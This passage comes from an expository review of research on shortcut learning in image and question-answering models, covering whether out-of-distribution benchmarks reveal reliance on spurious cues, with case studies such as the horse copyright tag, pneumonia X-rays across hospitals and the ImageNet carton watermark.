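OODSelect returns a list of examples, and someone still has to work out what they have in common. In Terra Incognita, Salaudeen and colleagues show selected pictures of bobcats that are partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while those in the unselected pictures are in the centre of the frame in daylight. They suggest daylight as a possible spurious feature. A targeted test could follow up this useful lead by changing the lighting while keeping the animal the same. But a half-hidden bobcat at night is also harder to recognise by its core features.

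The X-rays come with more information about each patient. Healthy cases were about as common in the selection as in the full test set (39% against 38%), but a category of other pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, was more common (68% against 61%). The selection also differed in patients' sex and race and in the presence of support devices. With tens of thousands of X-rays, even small differences can be statistically significant. These differences help show which patients the better models may serve less well, but the higher rate of pleural conditions does not identify a spurious feature, because these conditions are among the abnormalities the models are supposed to find.

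Salaudeen and colleagues used CLIP's image representations to pick the OOD examples furthest from the ID data, but this did not work as a substitute for the search. The correlations for these examples were often positive, and sometimes more strongly so than for random selections.

Salaudeen and colleagues also tried to automate the interpretation. One model captioned all the images, another proposed descriptions that might fit the selected images better than the rest, and CLIP ranked the proposals. The results included frost, motion blur and glare for Terra Incognita, which are plausible for a camera trap, but also extreme weather for the sketches in PACS and X-rays for the everyday photographs in VLCS. They conclude that the method is not reliable, because the descriptions do not capture how features relate to labels. Better captioning models might help, but some cues may have no description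 that people would recognise. As they point out, AI systems can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray using features that nobody has yet been able to see.

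## Studies that measure shortcut use and benchmark scores in the same models

A search through models' errors can find pictures on which a shortcut may be failing, but it cannot establish which cue is involved. Researchers can also start from a known cue. They measure how strongly each of several models relies on it, score the same models on a generic benchmark, and check whether the two results agree. If the benchmark detects that shortcut, models that rely on it more should score lower, at least compared with models of similar in-distribution accuracy. This comparison provides the most direct evidence available because researchers measure cue use separately from the benchmark score.

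### Five known shortcuts in question answering

In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared shortcut use with benchmark scores in ten extractive question-answering models, which read a passage and mark the words that answer a question. All ten were trained on SQuAD, a standard collection of such questions. The researchers trained five of the models themselves, and the other five were among the most downloaded question-answering models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in April 2025. All ten are small by 2026 standards.

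Earlier research had found five shortcuts that such models use. A model may choose an answer because it is near the question's words in the passage, or because it is the first entity of the right type, such as the first person's name for a "who" question. It may also choose an answer because rare keywords match between the question and answer, because the answer shares words with the question, or because the answer has a certain length.

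To measure reliance on a shortcut, Štefánik and colleagues split SQuAD's validation set into questions that the shortcut can solve and questions that it can't. If a model's accuracy is A₁ on the first part and A₂ on the second, its reliance is the relative drop, (A₁ − A₂)/A₁. They report a lower bound on this drop, using confidence intervals to allow for chance.

They then ranked the models by their reliance on shortcuts and by their scores on five OOD datasets from earlier studies, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. Apart from an adjustment for ties, this is

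τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

A value of 1 means the models with the best scores rely least on shortcuts, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

| Test set | Answer length | Distance | Entity | Keywords | Shared words | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (ID) | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| TriviaQA | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
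| AdversarialQA | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| SearchQA | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.27 | −0.09 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | −0.47 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Two of the five OOD datasets predicted shortcut use much less well than the ordinary ID test did. Ranking the models from highest to lowest NaturalQuestions score and from least to most shortcut reliance puts 24 pairs of models in the same order and 20 in the opposite order, which is barely better than chance. T5-Large scored highest on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, but its average reliance on shortcuts was 4.65%, compared with 3.61% for the least reliant model.

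TriviaQA did better than the ID test, SQuAD. The paper gives TriviaQA's correlation as 0.81 in one place and 0.87 in another, and the results for individual models yield 0.81. At 0.81, 40 pairs of models are in the same order and four are in the opposite order, compared with 37 and six for SQuAD, so TriviaQA's advantage is two or three pairs.

The comparison may also favor the ID test, because its score and the measure of reliance come from the same answers to the same questions. The correlation between the TriviaQA ranking and the shortcut ranking is still about 0.57 after controlling for ID accuracy. This is the study's best evidence that a generic OOD test can provide information about shortcuts that ID accuracy doesn't, though ten models are too few to be sure.

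τ varies widely between shortcuts, which the averages don't show. With ten models, chance is an unlikely explanation only when τ is above roughly 0.5. TriviaQA and AdversarialQA reach that level only for the distance shortcut, and no dataset comes close for answer length. Yet answer length caused the largest drop for every model, at least 10%. On NaturalQuestions, the models that relied on it more even tended to score higher, which would make sense if the answer lengths they had learned also suited that dataset.

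Štefánik and colleagues then checked whether the OOD datasets contain the same shortcuts as SQuAD. They trained a RoBERTa-Large model on each dataset and measured each model's reliance on SQuAD's shortcuts. The average drop was 3.17% after training on SQuAD, 2.79% for AdversarialQA, 3.09% for NewsQA and 3.22% for NaturalQuestions, but 15.28% for TriviaQA and 16.21% for SearchQA. They conclude that the training and OOD datasets share the same types of shortcut. This is like testing the cow classifier on OOD photographs that still show most of the cows on grass, where reliance on the landscape could stay hidden or even raise the score.

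Shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, because training on TriviaQA produced one of the models most reliant on shortcuts, yet TriviaQA was also the best test. Some of that model's 15.28% may not come from shortcuts. SQuAD's questions are unfamiliar data for a model trained on TriviaQA, so it may lose accuracy on the harder ones for other reasons. Štefánik and colleagues note that the two poorest tests have unusual formats, with separators between sections in SearchQA and references inside the passages in NaturalQuestions. They suspect that these datasets mostly measure how well a model handles the formatting.

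### Shape, texture and damaged pictures

Texture is one of the most studied cues in image classification. Researchers usually measure a model's reliance on it with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. A model's shape bias is the share of its answers that match the shape, counting only answers that match either the shape or the texture. People average 0.96, and most networks score far lower.

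Training on photographs repainted in artistic styles increases shape bias and also raises scores on ImageNet-C, a set of digitally damaged photographs. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested whether this means ImageNet-C detects reliance on texture, by changing shape bias in several ways. They trained small networks on 20 ImageNet classes, using altered pictures and then a mixture of those and ordinary photographs. Some networks trained on edge maps, which are black-and-white outlines without texture. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary photographs.

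| Altered training pictures | Shape answers (of 100) | Texture answers (of 100) | Accuracy on damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Photographs blended with repainted edge maps | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

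Training with edge maps made the network rely much more on shape, but its accuracy on damaged pictures fell slightly. The network with the highest accuracy on damaged pictures had a fairly weak shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that the variety of styles in training improves robustness to damage, and that the increase in shape bias is a by-product. If so, ImageNet-C would have ranked these networks by how varied their training pictures were, and anyone who used the scores to measure texture use would have misjudged the edge-map network.

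Another experiment started with a network trained on ordinary photographs and used blurred pictures to adjust only the scale and offset settings of its normalisation layers. Accuracy on blurred pictures rose from 43.0% to 77.3%. The network must already have had features that survive blurring, but they had carried little weight.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, made a broader comparison. They collected 48 versions of ResNet-50, all trained only on ImageNet but by different methods, and measured each one's shape bias and its reliance on coarse and fine detail. They also measured its critical band, the range of detail in which added noise disrupts recognition. Using the same architecture throughout matters because different architectures may differ both in these biases and in robustness. Here are six of the models, with accuracies in per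 cent:

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 0.21 | 76.2 | 41.1 | 36.2 |
| PixMix (altered pictures) | 0.26 | 78.1 | 53.0 | 40.3 |
| Added noise | 0.51 | 67.2 | 44.4 | 36.6 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix (heavy distortions) | 0.52 | 75.8 | 59.5 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial training (moderate strength) | 0.54 | 69.1 | 37.5 | 39.3 |
| Repainted photographs only | 0.81 | 60.2 | 39.8 | 40.2 |

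Three of these models have nearly the same shape bias, but their ImageNet-C scores range from 37.5% to 59.5%. Across all 48 models, none of the biases explained performance on every group of benchmarks. Shape bias had a strong negative correlation with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-style photographs. Among models that were not adversarially trained, it had a moderate positive correlation with accuracy on renditions, sketches and repainted photographs. The positive correlation makes sense because these tests change texture. It supports the use of generic benchmarks, but only for a cue that researchers already expected ImageNet-R to disrupt.

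Gavrikov and Keuper also found that ImageNet accuracy had an average correlation of 0.79 with most of the other benchmarks, so those benchmarks were in large part measuring general accuracy. The only bias associated with better scores on all the non-adversarial benchmark groups was the ability to recognise pictures from fine detail alone, which people can hardly do. They worried that this association might come from shortcuts in the datasets, but thought it unlikely that so many different datasets would contain the same ones.

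### Frequency shortcuts

A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns of different fineness and direction, known as frequencies. A frequency shortcut is a small set of these patterns that is enough for a model to recognise a class. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, developed a search for such sets that is fast enough for all 1,000 ImageNet classes:

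1. Divide the range of frequencies into large patches, and draw many random subsets that each contain 60% of the patches.
2. Filter training pictures so that only the frequencies in one subset remain, and measure the model's loss on each class. Repeat this for every subset.
3. For each class, keep the subsets with the lowest loss.
4. Draw new subsets from within these, using smaller patches, and repeat the process for six stages.

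About 5% of the frequencies remain at the end (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). A class counts as a shortcut class if the model still recognises more than a chosen share t of its pictures from these frequencies alone. The search took about nine days for one model. Nobody has to specify the pattern in advance, but the method considers only cues that a frequency filter can isolate.

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio analysed two sizes of ResNet, a vision transformer and a hybrid of the two designs, the compact convolutional transformer (CCT). The models generally recognised shortcut classes better than other classes on ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-C. They recognised both groups about equally well on sketches, and the shortcut classes less well on ImageNet-R. The researchers suggest this is because most of the shortcuts correspond to textures, which digital damage largely preserves but artistic renditions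 don't.

The ImageNet-C result alone would be weak evidence, because the shortcut classes were already easier on ordinary photographs. The reversal on ImageNet-R is more informative. Reliance on texture went with better results on ImageNet-C and worse results on ImageNet-R, so neither benchmark can serve as a general measure of shortcut use.

CCT and ResNet-50 have nearly equal ImageNet accuracies, at 80.57% and 80.1%. At a threshold of t = 0.5, CCT has 142 shortcut classes and ResNet-50 has 33, but CCT scores higher on ImageNet-C, at 57.73% against 48.85%. Someone who chose between them by ImageNet-C score would therefore pick the one with more frequency shortcuts, even after controlling for ImageNet accuracy. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio suggest that CCT also learns other features, so its reliance on a few frequencies does no harm on corrupted images.

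This comparison doesn't show that frequency shortcuts caused the better score. The researchers downloaded the two models from different sources, so the models may differ in training as well as design. In the table from Gavrikov and Keuper, training with heavy distortions raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet-C score from 41.1% to 59.5% with almost no change in ImageNet accuracy. The comparison is still a counterexample to the assumption that a higher ImageNet-C score means fewer shortcuts.

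How much this counts against the benchmark also depends on whether these patterns are spurious. At the strictest threshold, the only shortcut class for ResNet-18 was "window screen", which the network recognised in 66% of the full pictures and 94% of the filtered ones. A mesh is what makes something a window screen, so the pattern could well be a core feature.

Another problem is that the measure counts correct recognitions and ignores false alarms. A filter that made most pictures look like mesh would also raise the recognition rate for window screens. Something similar may have happened in a smaller experiment, which trained a network on Siamese cats and nine other classes. The network recognised 27% of artistic renditions of tabby cats as cats, and 89% after the researchers filtered the renditions to keep only the frequencies that dominated for Siamese cats. The counts of shortcut classes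 may therefore overstate how often a model depends on a few frequencies in complete pictures.

### Backgrounds and objects that usually appear together

ImageNet-C leaves backgrounds in place, while ObjectNet varies them on purpose, so a model that relies heavily on backgrounds should do relatively worse on ObjectNet. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) reports this pattern in adversarially trained networks. On several benchmarks, these networks relied more on spurious features than ordinary networks did. They also kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy on ObjectNet than ordinary networks did, but about the same share on ImageNet-C.

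This is encouraging for ObjectNet, but dividing one accuracy by the other does not fully correct for the lower ID accuracy of adversarially trained networks. If one network scores 76% on ImageNet and 30% on ObjectNet, and another scores 60% and 16%, both lose about the same amount on the probit scale, yet their ratios are 0.39 and 0.27. Some of the reported difference could therefore appear even if both groups of networks lay on the same line.

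*Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of such cues in 89 models without collecting new pictures. The study used a network whose internal features are relatively easy for people to interpret. For each ImageNet class, people looked at pictures that strongly activated the five most important features, and labelled each feature as core or spurious. They labelled 630 of the 5,000 pairs of class and feature as spurious, such as rippling water for otters. These 630 pairs were spread over 357 classes.

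They then gave every picture x in a class a score,

spuriosity(x) = average over the class's spurious features i of (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ)/σᵢ,

where rᵢ(x) is how strongly feature i responds to the picture, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that response within the class. For each class, they compared a model's accuracy on the ten validation pictures with the highest scores and the ten with the lowest.

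Accuracy fell by 10 to 30% in all 89 models when the cues were absent. Models that were more accurate with the cues were also more accurate without them, and their scores fell close to a straight line, as did those of the cow classifiers that all relied equally on the landscape. The models also tended to lose accuracy on the same classes, with the drops in any two models having an average correlation of 0.69. The surveys of many models could not determine whether models on a line share shortcuts or just do badly on the same pictures for other reasons. These results support shared shortcuts, although an otter on land might also be harder to recognise for reasons other than the missing water.

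In 15.7% of the classes the gap was negative, so the models did better without the cue. For example, accuracy on "car wheel" was 54.2% lower on the pictures with the strongest cues. The body of a car is a spurious feature for "car wheel" but a core feature for classes of car, so models often mislabel a wheel attached to a visible car. A fall in accuracy would be a poor guide to reliance on this cue, because removing the car makes the models more accurate.

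### CounterAnimal: a test built from CLIP's own errors

In that comparison of 89 models, zero-shot CLIP lay above the line, which is consistent with its high effective robustness on shifted versions of ImageNet. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argue that such tests overstate CLIP's robustness because researchers chose them to expose the shortcuts of models trained on ImageNet. CLIP learned from different images and may have different shortcuts.

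To look for shortcuts based on the background, researchers built the CounterAnimal dataset from animal photographs on iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife. They removed pictures in which the background largely hid the animal and labelled the backgrounds of the rest by hand. They then ran one CLIP model on the pictures and kept the classes in which its accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. The dataset covers 45 classes, with 7,174 photographs on the easier background and 5,926 on the harder one. The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass.

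Every other CLIP model tested also did worse on the harder backgrounds, though larger models generally lost less accuracy. More training data did not reliably help, but more carefully filtered data did. Two chat models built on CLIP, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, lost eight and ten points respectively on an easier version of the test with 20 possible answers.

CLIP's high scores on the shifted versions of ImageNet had not revealed this weakness. CounterAnimal also reversed the usual comparison, since models trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy than CLIP models. The size of that difference depends on which models one compares. These pairs have similar accuracy on the easier backgrounds:

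| Model | Training data | Easier background | Harder background |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% |
| VGG-11 | ImageNet | 73.4% | 56.1% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's collection | 85.4% | 70.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% |

On the harder backgrounds, the ImageNet models are ahead by 1.6 to 4.7 points. Some lead is likely even if both kinds of model rely on backgrounds equally, because the researchers selected pictures that were difficult for a CLIP model. That model had the largest fall, at 30.2 points, as one would expect from selecting on its errors. A dataset built similarly from an ImageNet model's errors might have favoured CLIP.

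CounterAnimal is good evidence that CLIP has weaknesses that the ImageNet tests missed, but weaker evidence that ImageNet models are more robust in general. Building it also required a hypothesis, because Wang, Lin and colleagues chose to examine backgrounds before they collected any errors.

They also prove that, in a simplified linear model of CLIP's training, if a prominent background feature almost always goes with the label, CLIP will use it and make many errors where that link breaks. Similarly, in an experiment with artificial coloured backgrounds, fine-tuning with CLIP's method left the model no more robust than ordinary training did.

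Later studies have questioned how much of the fall comes from the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that spurious background cues cannot be the only cause of CounterAnimal's gaps. For example, the CLIP model's accuracy fell from 87.8% for vultures against the sky to 41.8% for vultures in trees. But a vulture in the sky is usually flying with its wings spread, while one in a tree is usually perched with its wings folded, so the change in the bird's outline could account for some of the drop.

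*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by generating the same range of backgrounds, including water, snow, forest and desert, for all 33 classes in its benchmark. CounterAnimal is still used, however. *SwordBench* (2026) includes it among its datasets and describes it as evidence that CLIP bases its predictions partly on the background.

*From What to How* (2025) examined CLIP's internal features and found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, but much worse at handling ambiguous names, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and writing inside pictures. Its test pictures included 50 spurious features known from earlier work and new ones found through CLIP's features. Its finding on spurious correlations is more favourable than CounterAnimal's, but the two need not conflict, because the tests contain different cues. ObjectNet and ImageNet-C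 are not designed to vary ambiguity or writing, so a good score on them is little evidence about either weakness.

### From known cues to unknown ones

All these studies started from a cue that someone had already identified, or at least from a family of cues such as frequencies or backgrounds. They therefore can't show that a benchmark would detect shortcuts nobody anticipated, since a benchmark that detected every known shortcut could still miss unknown ones. They can still prove that a good score doesn't rule out shortcuts, because a single known shortcut that a benchmark misses is enough.

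No OOD dataset in the study tracked all five question-answering shortcuts. Even if one had, that result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with its missing up to about 45% of the shortcuts such models use. This rough estimate assumes that the five are a random sample of all those shortcuts. A dataset that misses a share m of them would then catch all five with probability (1 − m)⁵, which is 5% at m = 0.45.

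The known shortcuts are also unlikely to be a random sample. Researchers found them by noticing a pattern or running an existing test, so they are probably easier to detect than the unknown ones. Štefánik and colleagues note that they could not extend their study to other tasks because so few shortcuts are documented. They found seven known types of shortcut for question answering, five of which were significant for most of their models. They found three for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and only one for learning from examples in a prompt. These counts probably depend more on how hard people have looked than on how many shortcuts the models use.

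## Case reports and search methods: how unexpected shortcuts were found

Someone had to discover each known shortcut before anyone could measure it. How they found it is further evidence about whether generic benchmarks can detect unanticipated shortcuts. Either a drop in accuracy on shifted data prompted the search, or they found the shortcut some other way.

### A source tag on horse photographs

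For years, researchers compared image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, used it to study how much classifiers rely on an object's surroundings. They compared a neural network with an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of small image patches.

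Their tool, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards from a classifier's score f(x) for a class and gives each pixel p a share R_p of it, so that

Σ_p R_p = f(x).

Plotting the shares as colours gives a heatmap of the regions that raised or lowered the score. On horse pictures, the neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher-vector classifier's highlighted the bottom left corner, where some pictures had a small copyright tag. The ordinary test scores had not revealed this difference, since the two models had almost the same average precision on horses (81.60% and 80.45%).

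In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) report that about a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag. They edited pictures to confirm that the Fisher-vector classifier relied on it. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher-vector classifier's answer but left the neural network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher-vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". They say the tag had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

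Heatmaps therefore led researchers both to suspect a shortcut and to identify the cue. Neither paper reports a generic shift test, so the case doesn't show that such a test would have missed the tag. Horse pictures from another source would presumably have lacked the tag, and the classifier's score on horses would have fallen. But even a 20-point fall on horses would have lowered the average over 20 classes by only one point, and few people would have investigated so small a drop.

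### Pneumonia at other hospitals

The strongest case for testing on new sources comes from medicine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) asked whether networks that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays work at hospitals outside the training data. They started from a general doubt, citing Recht and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, rather than from a suspected cue.

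The study used 158,323 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH data had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources but only 0.815 on those from Indiana, so a generic test on data from other hospitals had flagged the model.

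Follow-up experiments traced the problem to the hospitals. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. A network trained to recognise the hospital identified it correctly in more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two sources. Heatmaps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians use to mark a patient's left or right side, but covering the tokens would not have solved the problem, because most regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify its source.

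The network's AUC fell from 0.931 on the combined test set to 0.815 on Indiana's X-rays. But it was lower still on each of the combined set's two hospitals alone, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH, so the fall doesn't mean that the network was worse at reading Indiana's X-rays. About three quarters of the patient pairs used to compute the combined AUC match a patient from one hospital with a patient from the other, and recognising the hospital is enough to rank most of those pairs correctly. Scoring the two hospitals separately would have revealed the problem without any outside data, provided that someone had recorded the hospital and thought to separate the scores.

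To check this explanation, Zech and colleagues built five training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Each had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH, and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC on new data from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
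| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia, the network scored higher on patients from the hospitals it was trained on and lower on patients from Indiana. The two scores were nearly equal when the hospital did not predict pneumonia.

External tests did not always show a drop in performance. Networks trained only on Mount Sinai X-rays or only on NIH X-rays did significantly worse on X-rays from the other institution, but not on those from Indiana. The Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the test could have missed even a sizeable loss. Someone who tested a single-hospital model only on the Indiana data might have concluded that it was sound.

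Zech and colleagues found another cue only because a network distinguished X-rays from Mount Sinai's emergency department and inpatient wards without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Looking through the images, they found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's X-rays were stored with inverted colours. Training a model to predict where data came from is a useful way to search for shortcuts, because researchers have to guess which sources matter but not how their images differ.

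Zech and colleagues also warn about cues that hold at most hospitals, which a test at a new hospital could miss. Their examples are the chest tubes described earlier and portable scanners, which doctors may use for sicker patients everywhere.

### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

Models that detect COVID-19 also performed worse at new hospitals before researchers looked for shortcuts. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined recent systems that looked accurate but failed in new hospitals. According to a Physics World news article about the work, *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers saw performance drop on new datasets and then decided to find the cues responsible.

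The researchers used saliency maps, which mark the regions that seem important to a model, along with manual image edits and generative methods that transform images. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where the researchers worked, also reported that the models favoured features such as text markers over clinical signs.

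This case also supports testing on new sources, since nobody had to anticipate the arrows to see that something was wrong. But DeGrave and colleagues caution that external data are not enough to ensure that a model relies on signs of disease, as the example of portable scanners suggests.

This work also missed some cues in such data. Almost three years later, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that an X-ray's contrast and sharpness, which depend on the equipment and its settings, can act as shortcuts. Because these properties affect the whole image, a map of important regions is poorly suited to finding them. The study instead proposes training "shortcut detective" models, which must meet a set of criteria before anyone relies on them.

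### The ImageNet watermark

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, discovered a shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures in the class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, naming a carton factory or a contact there. Saliency maps showed that ResNet-50 focused on the watermark. None of the validation pictures of cartons has one, and ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% of validation pictures overall. Li and colleagues do not say which of these observations they made first. The low score would have been a weak clue by itself, because ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class and some classes are hard.

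They then built a targeted test, ImageNet-W, by adding a similar transparent watermark to every validation picture. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average fall across their models was 10.7 points.

The shortcut may not explain all of this fall, because the watermark also covers part of the object. ResNet-50 lost 26.7 points of accuracy, but the average probability it assigned to "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points. The results for actual cartons are clearer evidence of the shortcut. Adding the watermark raised ResNet-50's accuracy on them by 40 points, though it should have made them slightly harder to see. Zero-shot CLIP models gained 12 to 16 points. Li and colleagues also found watermarked cartons in LAION.

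ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and ImageNetV2 had all been available for at least two years by then, but their average scores could hardly have revealed this shortcut. On ordinary pictures, ResNet-50 gave "carton" an average probability of 0.07%, close to the 0.1% expected for one of a thousand classes. Without a watermark, the shortcut lowers accuracy only on cartons, and a 40-point drop on one class in a thousand lowers overall accuracy by just 0.04 points. The serious errors occur when a watermark appears on a picture of something else, and none of these benchmarks adds watermarks.

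A model that scores better on a benchmark can also rely more on the watermark. In Gavrikov and Keuper's comparison, a ResNet-50 trained only on repainted photographs scored higher on ImageNet-R than an ordinary one. In Li and colleagues' tests, the watermark raised such a model's accuracy on cartons by 52 points, compared with 40 for the ordinary one. The 12-point difference amounts to six pictures, so it is only suggestive.

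### Shortcuts that left no report

Tests on data from new sources gave the first warning in two of these four cases. This proportion does not estimate a detection rate, because reported cases are a biased sample. Shortcuts that nobody finds go unreported, and people search harder for shortcuts when accuracy has already fallen.

Suppose there are 100 shortcuts, and shifted tests lower the score for half of them. If researchers trace 20 of those 50 and find 5 of the other 50 by chance, then 80% of the published cases will have started with a drop in accuracy, although the true rate is 50%. The bias can also run the other way, because researchers who develop heatmap methods have a reason to publish cases in which they used a heatmap to find something that test scores had not revealed.

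The cues also suggest that these cases are a selected sample. All four involve a tag, token, arrow or watermark that a person can easily see once a map highlights it, unlike differences in contrast or sharpness.

### Dividing up a fall in accuracy

One way to look for the cause of a drop in accuracy is to work out how much each change in the data contributed to it. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) does this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. Here the contributors are the separate processes that generate the data, such as the distribution of patients' ages or the way vital signs depend on age.

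For a set S of these processes, let Val(S) be the change in performance if only the processes in S moved to their new distributions. With n processes in total, the share of process d is

Attr(d) = (1/n) Σ_S [Val(S ∪ {d}) − Val(S)] / (n − 1 choose |S|),

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out d. Suppose that accuracy falls by 2 points if only the inputs change, by 6 if only the labelling changes, and by 12 if both do. The share of the inputs is the average of 2 and 12 − 6, or 4 points, and the share of the labelling is the average of 6 and 12 − 2, or 8 points. The shares always add up to the total.

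Data in which only some of the processes have changed is usually unavailable, so the method estimates Val(S) by giving more weight to training examples that resemble the new data. This works only if everything in the new data could also have occurred in training, which may not be true when a shortcut fails on a new kind of scanner or background.

In one test, the researchers removed many older patients from the training data of a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on hospitals in the Midwest of the United States and tested it on hospitals in the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to age, and adding older patients to the training data reduced the drop in performance by 36.6%. The researchers knew that they had changed the ages, but not how much of the error this should explain, so the test is stronger evidence that age contributed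 than that it contributed 29.5%. They also report correct attributions on three other datasets in which they knew what had changed, including Colored MNIST.

In these experiments, the right answer was among the options. The method requires a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, and Zhang and colleagues prove that such knowledge is necessary. In their example, a model predicts Y from X, and two different changes raise its error by exactly the same amount: changing the mean of Y when Y causes X, and changing the mean of X when X causes Y.

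For whole photographs, the available options are coarse. On the tumour slides of Camelyon17, the method attributed most of the loss to a change in the images and little to a change in how images relate to labels. That helps in choosing a remedy, but it does not separate the effects of dyes from those of scanners. To do that, someone would first have to name and measure those features, as with the decomposition by Cai and colleagues.

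### Grouping heatmaps and errors

Other methods look for patterns across many pictures. Checking heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps automatically and leaves a person to interpret the groups. When they applied it to the Fisher-vector classifier, it separated four ways the classifier recognised a horse: by the horse and rider, the tag on upright pictures, the tag on wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment.

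SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed sound. The researchers had padded the edges of the pictures because the network needed square inputs. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had missed this earlier when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's predictions, which confirmed the finding. Nobody had proposed this cue before SpRAy found it, but with natural data there is no way to know how many others it missed.

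One can also group errors instead of heatmaps, as OODSelect does when it searches for pictures on which better models do worse. It is easier to judge how well errors point to a cue when the cue is known. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) tested this on several datasets with known shortcuts. One is UrbanCars, which Li and colleagues built by pasting a car and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, onto a town or country background. In its training set, the background and the second object each match the type of car 95% of the time.

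For each class, Alavi collected up to 200 held-out pictures that a model got wrong or barely right, and 500 training pictures that it got right with the highest confidence. The table shows the share of pictures in each group in which the cue pointed to the wrong class.

| Class | Misleading cue | Difficult pictures | Confident pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds (Waterbirds) | Water in the background | 93% | 0% |
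| Water birds (Waterbirds) | Land in the background | 64% | 1% |
| Urban cars (UrbanCars) | Country background | 75% | 0% |
| Urban cars (UrbanCars) | Country object | 80% | 0% |
| Blond hair (CelebA portraits) | The person is a man | 27% | 1% |

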